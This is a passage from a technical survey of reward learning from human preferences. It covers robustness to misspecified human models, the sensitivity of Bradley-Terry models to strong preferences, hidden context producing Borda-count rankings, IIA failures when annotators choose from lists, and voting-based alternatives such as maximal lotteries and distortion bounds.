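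Let $f$ be the learner's model of how a person's reward determines their behaviour, and $g$ the rule the person really follows. If the true reward is $R$, the learner sees the behaviour $g(R)$ and looks for a reward $\hat R$ that explains it, so that $f(\hat R) = g(R)$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if every such $\hat R$ is within a distance $\epsilon$ of $R$. They also require that the learner come within $\epsilon$ when its model is right, that $f$ be able to explain any behaviour $g$ can produce, and that $f$ and $g$ differ.

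For the Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models, they then characterise every error that the learner can tolerate. The learner is $\epsilon$-robust exactly when

$$g(R) = f(t(R)) \quad\text{for some } t \text{ with } d(R, t(R)) \le \epsilon \text{ for every } R$$

In other words, the person must behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward. For example, a Boltzmann learner can tolerate a driver who follows the Boltzmann rule while caring slightly too much about speed, but it has no guarantee if no nearby reward would explain the driver's behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calculates how different the reward may be. Once the parts that can't affect the ranking of policies are removed, $t$ may change the rest by about $2\epsilon$ of its length, so a tolerance of 0.05 allows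 a change of about 10%.

The model that assumes the person acts optimally does worse. Two rewards can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently, so even perfect data from an optimal person leave the reward uncertain. If the tolerance for error in the reward is small enough, this model isn't robust to any misspecification, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions.

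Errors of the kind permitted above can have little effect. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a nearby reward fully explains the expert's behaviour, which is a condition of the same form. This covers, for example, an expert who is more or less random than the learner assumes. The bound on the lost value then grows with the square of the relative mismatch in $\beta$, so a 10% mismatch contributes a factor of 0.01 and a 20% mismatch a factor of 0.04. On the STARC metric, a wrong $\beta$ causes no error, because it only rescales the reward. The dispute is therefore about errors that no nearby reward can explain.

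### Arbitrarily small deviations

A learner can infer a very wrong reward even when the person always stays close to its model. Skalse and Abate call $g$ a $\delta$-perturbation of $f$ if, for every reward, the two rules produce policies within a distance $\delta$ of each other. They prove that small perturbations lead to small reward errors exactly when $f$ turns very different rewards into clearly different policies, and that no continuous behavioural model does this for any $\delta$ above 0 and any tolerance for reward error below the maximum of 1. The Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models are both continuous, so neither is robust to even arbitrarily small deviations. The third standard model, the optimal one, also fails, for the reason given above.

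The proof uses people who are almost indifferent between their options. Suppose one person values action $A$ at 0.01 and $B$ at 0, and another has the two values reversed. With $\beta = 1$, the first person picks $A$ 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. The STARC distance between their rewards is the largest possible, but shifting the first person's choice probabilities by half a percentage point makes them identical to the second's.

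Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such rewards may be unlikely. They prove that considering only rewards of a certain size isn't enough to solve the problem. For example, a person choosing between rewards of 10.01 and 10 is still almost indifferent, because the rewards are large only due to a shared constant that has no effect on behaviour.

A more careful restriction does work. The learner first removes the parts of the reward that can't affect the ranking of policies, then fixes the size of what remains, which excludes indifferent people. With two actions and a reward gap of exactly 1 either way, the probability of choosing the first action is either 73% or 27%, and a small deviation can't turn one into the other. With finitely many states and actions, the same holds for the Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models in general. Each model is a continuous function that assigns different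 action probabilities to different standardised rewards, so rewards that are far apart must produce probabilities that differ by at least some minimum amount. That minimum may be tiny in a large problem. The restriction also assumes that the person has a clear preference about something, which seems reasonable for anyone whose choices are worth learning from.

### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

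Two further results don't depend on indifference. If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, none of the three standard models is $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5. The same is true if the learner is wrong about how actions lead to outcomes, even for a single action in a single state.

Skalse and Abate explain the first result with a traveller who can go straight to a destination or stop somewhere on the way. If the traveller's discount factor is 0.90, adding 900 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the step after it doesn't change the traveller's behaviour, because $900 - 0.90 \times 1000 = 0$. With a discount factor of 0.89, the same change makes the stop more attractive by 10, which may be enough to reverse the choice of route. A learner that assumes 0.89 infers the same reward before and after the change, because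 the traveller's behaviour is the same. But the two rewards are very different under a discount factor of 0.89, so the learner must be badly wrong about one of them.

The example requires very large rewards that almost cancel. A discount error of 0.01 needs reward changes of around 1,000 to shift the choice by 10, and an error of 0.001 needs changes of around 10,000. If no reward in this example could change by more than 10, an error of 0.01 could shift the choice by at most 0.1. The effect would then be proportional to the error in the discount factor, much as Hong and colleagues found for the bound on the squared reward error. The two papers reach different conclusions largely because Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, while Hong and colleagues assume that the data constrain the reward in every direction. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption usually fails, since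 many rewards fit the same behaviour equally well.

The result about dynamics works similarly. On a slippery board, a player who tries to go right moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time, and the other directions work the same way. The first reward function gives 3 for moving straight right, −3 for moving straight left and 0 for any other move. The second gives −3 for straight right, 3 for straight left, 3 for either diagonal to the right, −3 for either diagonal to the left and 0 for straight up or down. On the slippery board, both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down, so no behaviour there can distinguish them. On a dry board, where every move goes as planned, the two reward functions are opposites.

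This example would not work if the reward could depend only on the direction the player chose. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward. They also note that their definition is worst-case, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough for failure. If the true reward is very likely to be simple and the learner prefers simple rewards, the model only needs to be robust on the set of simple rewards.

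### What carries over to comparisons

For comparisons, let $f$ be the Bradley-Terry model, which outputs a table of choice probabilities instead of a policy. The definition of robustness and the condition for it don't involve actions over time, so both still apply. With unlimited data on every pair, a Bradley-Terry learner is guaranteed a small reward error exactly when annotators choose as Bradley-Terry annotators with a slightly different reward would.

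Few realistic flaws meet that condition. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and 10% of the labels are again flipped. Neighbouring responses still appear to be 0.78 apart, but the first and last appear to be only 1.42 apart. Two gaps of 0.78 add up to about 1.55, so no set of rewards reproduces all three probabilities, and the learner fails the definition. A real learner would take the closest fit. If each pair comes up equally often, the rewards in that fit are, by symmetry, evenly spaced and in the right order, so their STARC distance from the truth is zero even though the learner fails the definition.

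The result about arbitrarily small deviations also applies here, because the Bradley-Terry model is continuous. Reward gaps of 0.02 and −0.02 produce choice probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5%. As before, the reply is that if annotators are that close to indifferent about every response, picking the wrong one makes little difference to them. An argument like the one against the optimal model also applies, because an annotator who never makes mistakes reveals only the order of the responses, which doesn't determine how to rank policies that mix them.

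The results about discounting and dynamics don't apply to the usual comparison of two complete responses. The annotator judges each response as a whole, so there is no later reward to discount. How likely each outcome was doesn't matter either, because the annotator sees what happened. These results could apply if annotators compared longer stretches of behaviour by their discounted rewards, or judged actions by what they expected to follow.

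*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) extends this concern to policies trained on a learned reward. Such a policy can have high regret even when the learned reward fits the comparisons with low training error.

### Strong preferences

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study comparisons directly. They ask how much a model's prediction for one pair changes when the preference in another pair changes slightly. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that response $i$ beats response $j$. If the learner knows how $i$ and $j$ each fare against a third response $k$, its link function $F$ determines the remaining probability:

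$$p_{ij} = F\big(F^{-1}(p_{ik}) + F^{-1}(p_{kj})\big)$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, this amounts to multiplying odds:

$$\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \frac{p_{ik}}{1-p_{ik}} \cdot \frac{p_{kj}}{1-p_{kj}}$$

Suppose $i$ beats $k$ 99% of the time and $k$ beats $j$ 1% of the time. The odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, so the model predicts an even split between $i$ and $j$. If the first figure falls to 98%, the odds for $i$ against $j$ become 49 to 99, and the predicted chance that $i$ beats $j$ drops to 33%. If the first figure rises to 99.9%, that chance rises to 91%.

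Xu and Kankanhalli call a prediction $M$-sensitive to one of the probabilities behind it if its rate of change with respect to that probability is greater than $M$ in absolute value. For the Bradley-Terry model, the rate is

$$\frac{\partial p_{ij}}{\partial p_{ik}} = \frac{p_{kj}(1-p_{kj})}{(p_{ik}+p_{kj}-2p_{ik}p_{kj}-1)^2}$$

which is about 25 at the starting point of the example. They prove that, however large $M$ is, some combination of probabilities makes the prediction $M$-sensitive. This holds for any link that is smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing from 0 to 1, so replacing the logistic curve with the probit wouldn't help.

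The problem arises when $i$ and $j$ both beat $k$ almost every time, because comparing two good answers with a terrible one shows little about which good one is better. But the prediction is very stable if $i$ nearly always beats $k$ and $k$ nearly always beats $j$. High sensitivity also occurs in only a small share of the possible pairs of probabilities. According to Xu and Kankanhalli's formula, the rate is above 2 for about 7% of them and above 10 for about 0.3%.

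Ordinary sampling error is enough to cause large reward errors. If $i$ truly beats $k$ 99% of the time and 100 annotators compare them, there is a 26% chance that $i$ wins 98 times or fewer and a 37% chance that it wins all 100. If it wins all 100, maximum likelihood pushes the estimated reward gap to infinity. The simplest remedy is to ask annotators to compare $i$ and $j$ directly.

Engineers can also weaken strong preferences deliberately. Suppose they smooth the labels, as if 10% of them had been replaced by coin flips. The 99%, 98% and 1% in the example become 94.1%, 93.2% and 5.9%, and the same change in the data now lowers the prediction only from 50% to 46%. The drawback is that the learner infers a gap of 2.8 for a 99% preference instead of 4.6. Xu and Kankanhalli regard this trade-off as unavoidable. They suggest that accurate strong preferences may matter more for a model that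 only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, and that stability may matter more for a general-purpose model.

They also prove that the Plackett-Luce model for rankings of three or more responses has a smaller sensitive region than the Bradley-Terry model. For $M = 2$, its area is at most 0.042, against 0.074 for pairs, and it shrinks as the lists get longer. However, the two areas measure different things, because the calculation for rankings concerns how the probability of one complete ranking changes with that of another. The link between rewards and odds is the same in both models. Longer lists also cost more to collect, and the result assumes that annotators' rankings satisfy IIA.

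### Strong preferences in language models

To test whether trained language models behave this way, Xu and Kankanhalli built artificial datasets of preferences between dogs, cats and birds. In each, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. They varied how often the second beat the third from 0% to 100% in five-point steps, and included no comparisons of the first with the third. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct three times on each dataset, then asked it 200 times whether it preferred the first animal or the third.

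After fairly small changes in the data, the models went from almost never preferring an option to almost always preferring it. A second model, zephyr-7b-alpha, gave similar results, and the swings were smaller when the first preference was 50% instead of 99%. But some large swings occurred where the theory predicts low sensitivity, which Xu and Kankanhalli suspect was due to existing biases in the models or difficulties in training. The experiment therefore shows that the models were unstable, but not that the comparison model was the only cause.

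They also checked how common strong preferences are by running two public reward models on 8,552 pairs from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset of conversations. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave the annotators' chosen response a probability of at least 99% in 21% of pairs. OpenAssistant's much smaller DeBERTa model did so in 2% of pairs.

These are the models' predictions, and the annotators' preferences may have been much weaker. In the same counts, when the Nvidia model gave either response at least a 90% chance of being preferred, the annotators chose that response only 69% of the time. For the OpenAssistant model, the figure was 94%. Much of the apparent strength of the Nvidia model's preferences was therefore overconfidence, at least on this dataset.

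In one example, a user asks for a poison that would make someone ill. The Nvidia model gives the reply "Why do you want to know this?" a 99.9% chance of beating a long, harmful answer and a 95% chance of beating a shorter one. When Xu and Kankanhalli added a sentence to the reply expressing reluctance to tell the user, its chance fell slightly against the long answer, to 98.2%, but fell to 44% against the shorter one, so the model now ranked the shorter harmful answer above the reluctant reply.

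The first change, from 99.93% to 98.2%, means the extra sentence lowered the reply's score by about 3.3, which is not a small change in reward. The logistic curve is so flat near 100% that this drop barely affects the probability, and it would barely affect the training loss either. Anyone checking such a model should therefore look at its scores as well as its predicted probabilities.

### When the learner assumes the wrong kind of person

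The theorems describe the worst case. *Human irrationality*, by Chan, Critch and Dragan, tested reward learning on simulated people whose biases included optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. A learner that wrongly assumed the Boltzmann rule sometimes did worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. This can happen because the learner becomes confident in the wrong reward.

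The irrationality itself did much less harm, and often helped. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a learner that identified the correct reward with certainty would have gained 1.39 nats of information. A learner that knew the driver planned only three steps ahead gained 0.70. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the learner gained almost nothing, because all four rewards led to similar driving. In small random environments, every bias tested except one modelled on loss aversion could make behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour, if the learner knew about the bias.

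Those failures came from large modelling errors. Chan and colleagues also tested smaller ones, with learners that assumed the right type of human bias but the wrong strength. In many cases these learners did much better than ones that assumed the Boltzmann rule. Even learners that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a low discount factor, did better than learners that ignored short-sightedness.

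This result is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount factors, probably because the learner had few reward functions to choose from. In the random environments, only three of the ten states could give a reward, and each reward had four possible values, so the learner couldn't add 900 at one step and subtract 1,000 at the next. A neural reward model can represent far more reward functions, and Chan and colleagues didn't test one.

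## The case that one reward function cannot describe many people's choices

So far we have assumed that one true reward lies behind the annotators' choices, and asked how well the learner recovers it. But most reward models learn from the pooled choices of many people. If those people want different things, there is no single reward to recover, and a better model of human error wouldn't help much, because much of what looks like error is disagreement.

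Annotators may split 60/40 between two responses because everyone slightly prefers the first and sometimes picks the second by mistake, or because 60% firmly prefer the first and 40% firmly prefer the second. A Bradley-Terry learner infers the same reward gap in both cases. In the second case, it is in effect counting votes, and the result depends on the voting rule.

### Reward learning as a vote

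Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified the rule. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the training data, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. They prove that when a Bradley-Terry learner trains on data with hidden context, it ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. With $m$ responses, the Borda score of response $a$ is its average chance of beating each of the others:

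$$\mathrm{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ over } b)$$

The theorem requires unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give each response any value. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for candidates drawn from any distribution, where a candidate's score is its chance of beating a random draw from that distribution (a later section covers how much this matters). The third condition is the least realistic. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward restricted to a weighted sum of features can't reproduce Borda count in general. A neural reward model is more flexible, but it still shares its parameters across prompts.

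The proof is short. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each reward is zero, which means that

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ over } b)$$

The fitted model therefore predicts exactly the number of wins that each response had. Adding $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ to the left side, for comparing $a$ with itself, makes that side the same increasing function of $\hat r(a)$ for every response. So a response with more wins must have a higher reward.

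Suppose that 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes when choosing.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B has the highest score and so the highest reward, although 60% of people rank A first. Solving the equations above gives B a reward 0.31 higher than A's. The fitted model therefore predicts that people choose B over A 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%.

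Whether this is a bad outcome depends on how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is also its average percentile across people's individual rankings. A comes first for 60% of people and last for the rest, while B never comes last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda count favours broad acceptability, and its critics object that this can reward bland answers over distinctive ones.

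Percentiles are a poor measure of how strongly people feel, though. Suppose a 60% majority values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 10 and 5. B then has the highest average value, 9.4 against 6 for A. If the majority's values are instead 10, 1 and 0 and the minority's are 8, 10 and 9, A averages 9.2 and B only 4.6. Each group ranks the responses the same way in both cases, so the comparisons are the same too. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm that sees only such comparisons can always rank responses by their average value.

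Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A few users badly need that information. The learner receives only the users' choices, most of which favour other content, so it lowers the reward for mentioning the grant.

Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the majority pretends to prefer C to B. B's score falls to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5, so A wins with 0.6.

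Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if it adds independent, identically distributed noise to each response's value, the learned order matches the order of average values, under a mild condition on the noise. This result applies to careless annotators with shared tastes, but not to the Pell Grant example, because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about most other content.

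### Learning how much people disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a way to detect the problem, distributional preference learning. Their reward model gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of one score. In the simpler of two versions, the range is a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right)$$

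where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, spreads probability over ten fixed reward levels. A response that some people love and others hate should get a wide range. Engineers can then be cautious and rank responses by the low end of the range, here the first percentile.

They tested this on Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model's input doesn't include which standard an annotator applied. At first this caused little trouble, because the standard could be predicted from the prompt, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The experiment therefore shows the effect hidden context can have, but doesn't measure how much of it the original data contained.

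They trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate below is how often the reward model scored the harmful response higher.

| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
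| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal curve, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal curve, both, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the cautious ranking, both versions that learned a range had a higher jailbreak rate than the standard model. But the ranges did show that the data mixed two kinds of labels. In the normal-curve version, the response explained 89% of the variation in reward for helpfulness labels and 77% for harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined.

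These results come from a small model and from jailbreaks written in 2023, and no language model was trained on the rewards. The theorem has had more influence than the method. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes several lines of work that followed. Shirali and colleagues showed in 2025 that the result of pooled training differs from the average of individual choice probabilities, and that the size of the difference depends on how widely preferences vary. Others have proposed MaxMin-RLHF, personalised models, and a learning method under which annotators gain little by lying.

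### When annotators choose from longer lists

Disagreement causes a different error when annotators pick their favourite from three or more responses. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) attribute this error to the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the assumption that adding an option does not change the ratio between the choice probabilities of the other options.

Their example works like the red and blue buses. A system guesses a person's favourite pet, and half of all people like dogs and half like cats. If the options are "dog", "cat" and "feline", cat lovers pick one of the last two at random, so the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. A learner that fits its rewards to these shares gives "dog" a reward $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) higher than "cat", even though the two animals are equally popular.

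The same effect can put a minority's favourite on top. Suppose that 60% of people like one kind of response and 40% like another, and that nobody cares about differences within a kind. Every list has two responses of the majority's kind, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and one of the minority's kind, $y_3$. The majority splits its vote, so the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The rewards that reproduce them satisfy

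$$\hat r(y_3) - \hat r(y_1) = \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} = \ln\frac{4}{3} \approx 0.29$$

The learner gives the highest reward to the response that 60% of people like less. If annotators compare only $y_1$ and $y_3$, 60% choose $y_1$ and 40% choose $y_3$, and the learner correctly gives $y_1$ the higher reward, by $\ln(3/2)$, or 0.41.

Xu and colleagues prove a general version for lists whose responses come from the reference policy. Let $p$ be the share of people who like the first kind, $\zeta$ the share of the policy's responses that are of that kind, and $n \geq 3$ the length of the lists. The learner ends up favouring the second kind if

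$$p < F(\zeta), \qquad F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^n}{1 - \zeta^n - (1-\zeta)^n}$$

$F(\zeta)$ is the average share of first-kind responses in lists that contain both kinds. The failure occurs when this share is larger than the share of people who prefer the first kind. If $\zeta$ is 0.8, that means support below 60% for lists of three and below 66% for lists of four, and the threshold approaches 80% as the lists get longer. A policy that already produces mostly what people like makes the failure more likely, because its good responses compete with each other. For pairs, $F(\zeta)$ is always one half, so a majority can't lose.

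The proposition also states that the trained policy will eventually produce only the second kind. This holds for both the standard pipeline and DPO, but it depends on the KL penalty in Xu and colleagues' objective becoming negligible as the dataset grows. With a fixed penalty, how far the policy shifts depends on $\tau$. If the reference policy produces the majority's kind 80% of the time and the learned reward is $\ln(4/3)$ higher for the other kind, the majority's share falls to 75% at $\tau = 1$ and to 18% at $\tau = 0.1$.

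They also tested the effect on a real reward model, using the single prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to prefer informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30% of the time. The researchers built two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query had one answer from each model in the first set, and one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4 in the second. In both sets, the simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time.

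The reward model, built on Google's small language model PaLM 2 XXS, was trained on each set and then used to predict choices for 1,000 new pairs. Its accuracy was about 70% after training on pairs and below 50% after training on lists of four, where it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. The theory predicts this because three GPT-4 answers that share 70% of the choices get about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%.

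The experiment clearly shows that the error persists in a neural network, but it gives little evidence of how often the error occurs in practice, because the simulated annotators were nearly indifferent between answers from the same model and every list had the same unbalanced mix of answers. Xu and colleagues report similar results for other prompts.

### Turning lists into pairs

One possible remedy is to break each list into pairs and train on those. Xu and colleagues suggest that this could be more robust, but warn that it may have other flaws. A short calculation shows that whether it works depends on which pairs the engineers keep.

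Suppose they record that the chosen response beat each of the others. Let $p_i$ be the share of annotators who choose response $i$ from the list. Among the recorded pairs of $i$ and $j$, the two responses win in the ratio $p_i$ to $p_j$, so the learned gap is $\ln(p_i/p_j)$, the same as from the whole list. With shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the minority's response still comes out ahead by $\ln(4/3)$. The learner ranks responses by how many people put them first, as in plurality voting, which is known for splitting the vote between similar candidates.

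Now suppose each annotator ranks the whole list, and the engineers keep every pair from every ranking. The 60% who like $y_1$ and $y_2$ rank both above $y_3$, and the other 40% rank $y_3$ first. In the resulting pairs, $y_1$ beats $y_3$ 60% of the time, so the error disappears. The rankings show that people who chose $y_1$ also preferred $y_2$ to $y_3$, which the first method discarded. Fitting the Plackett-Luce model to the full rankings also gives the right order here, with a gap of $\ln 2$.

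Current pipelines use both kinds of conversion. According to Halpern and colleagues, engineers often turn rankings of several responses into pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes another common method, in which a model generates $N$ responses to a prompt and a person, a reward model or an AI judge picks the best. Engineers then pair the best response with either a random one of the others or the worst. The table applies these methods to the two examples in this section.

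| Training data | Lead of $y_1$ over $y_3$, which 40% prefer | Winner among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.41 | B |
| Favourite from the list of three | −0.29 | A |
| Favourite paired with each of the others | −0.29 | A |
| Favourite paired with a random other | −0.29 | A |
| Favourite paired with the worst | 0.41 | B |
| Every pair from full rankings | 0.41 | B |

Pairing the best response with a random one keeps the error, while pairing the best with the worst removes the error. Majority rule would give $y_1$ a positive lead and make A the winner, but no row has both. When the best is paired with the worst, B always beats A in the data, because the majority never ranks B last and so never contributes a comparison between A and B.

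Pukdee and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about both methods. They show that, as $N$ grows, the rewards learned by either method approach a target that ranks responses correctly. However, they assume that a single underlying reward determines which response is best, so disagreement cannot split the vote. That assumption may be reasonable when one AI judge labels all the data, but it is less reasonable for a crowd of annotators or a judge prompted with varying instructions.

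### How far pairs avoid the problem

The strongest objection to Xu and colleagues' argument is their own concession that the flaw is not pronounced in the most common approach, which fits a reward to pairs and then optimises a policy against it. Their results showing that reward learning and DPO fail require lists of at least three items, so anyone who collects genuine pairs avoids this particular error.

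Some other training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning trains a language model to give each response a probability that reflects how many people prefer it. Suppose that 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 possible wordings, and 40% prefer one with 100. Inclusive learning makes each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. But the second idea has ten times as many wordings, so the first appears only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, which have more possible wordings. They also prove that sequence likelihood calibration, another way of training directly on preferences, fails in a similar way.

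Comparing responses in pairs doesn't stop third options from affecting standard reward learning either. If A and B are the only responses in the earlier example, A wins with 60%. Adding C makes B rank first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. C could be just a slightly worse copy of B that loses to B every time. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer.

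Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, confirmed the effect in a language model. They generated 2,048 comparisons between colours from a simulated population with the same 60/40 split, in which three people in five preferred blue to red to green and the other two preferred red to green to blue. They then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using a learned reward and PPO. The model almost always answered blue when the data covered only red and blue, but almost always answered red when the data also included green.

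Xiao and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) summarises it as showing that standard preference training does respect majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But with only one label per pair, a majority of the labels can differ from a majority of the people. If a different random person labels each of the three pairs in the example, A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%.

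Longer lists also provide information that pairs don't. If 60% of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$ and 60% prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, IIA predicts shares of 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% when all three appear together. The actual shares of 30%, 30% and 40% show that $y_1$ and $y_2$ compete for the same people. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of information by replacing the standard model with a correlated probit, in which a person who values one response highly may also tend to value similar ones. It proves that choices of the best of three are enough to learn this model efficiently. This suggests that the error comes from fitting lists with a model that assumes IIA, rather than from the lists themselves.

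### Replacing the reward with a vote or a game

If a single reward can't represent a divided population, engineers could drop the reward and choose a voting rule deliberately. Some already change the rule, perhaps without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues note that many pipelines collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice. The learner then ranks responses by how many head-to-head votes they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, A comes first because it wins both of its head-to-head votes.

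Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries instead. A lottery here is a set of probabilities for giving each response, and a maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats on average. If one response wins a majority against every other, the maximal lottery always gives that response. If the majorities form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, it mixes the responses. The lottery is the solution of a two-player game:

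$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\ y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \text{ over } y')\big]$$

Each player picks a policy and wins if people prefer its response. Munos and colleagues had already proposed training language models this way in 2023 and called it Nash learning from human feedback. Their method learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, without scoring either one, and then looks for a policy that no other policy can beat. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, apart from the KL penalty, this method produces a maximal lottery.

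In their colour experiments, a related self-play method almost always answered blue, the majority's favourite, whether or not green was an option. When the population's preferences formed a cycle, the self-play method gave each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained on a reward settled on a single colour. These tests had one-word answers and at most three options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the links between voting theory and such methods as preprint-level work rather than settled practice.

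Majority rule doesn't solve the problem in the Pell Grant example. With only two responses, Borda count, the Copeland rule and maximal lotteries all pick the one that more people prefer, however much the minority needs the other.

### How much average satisfaction is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each user assigns each response a value between 0 and 1 and compares responses by the Bradley-Terry rule, using their own values and a shared $\beta$. A method's distortion is the highest average value any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average value the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the average value of the best permitted policy.

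If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 1.08 at $\beta = 1$, 2.5 at $\beta = 5$ and 5 at $\beta = 10$. The more reliably people choose what they prefer, the worse the guarantee becomes, because people who rarely make mistakes reveal little about how strongly they feel.

The proof uses a population in which a minority has strong preferences and the majority has weak ones. Take $\beta = 5$, and suppose that about 20% of users value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 80% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The majority is nearly indifferent, so its members often pick the special response by mistake, and the combined choices split about evenly for every pair. The special response has an average value of 0.20 and the others 0.08,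 but the comparisons cannot be used to identify it.

Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference. Standard reward learning does worse. Without a limit, its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, and when $\beta$ is large it is at least about $\beta$, which is roughly twice the optimum. With a limit on the KL divergence, its distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

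That exponential result depends on comparisons that don't match the reference policy. Nearly all of them involve one response that the policy almost never gives. Fitting those comparisons well leads the learner to misrank the two responses that the policy can choose between. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared responses come from the reference policy. All of these figures are for the worst-case population, and typical losses may be much smaller.

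Every method above gives all users the same policy. If half of users value only one response and half value only another, a shared policy can give users the response they value no more than half the time on average, while a policy that depends on the user can always do so. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to this case. Its algorithm gives every group in a list, even when groups overlap, the same optimal guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population, again from one comparison per user. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

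They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and measured satisfaction with held-out ratings. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method requires each user's group memberships during both training and use, and someone has to choose the groups in advance. Disagreement within a group remains hidden context, so the worst-case bound still applies there.

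## The case for learning a reward without assuming the link function

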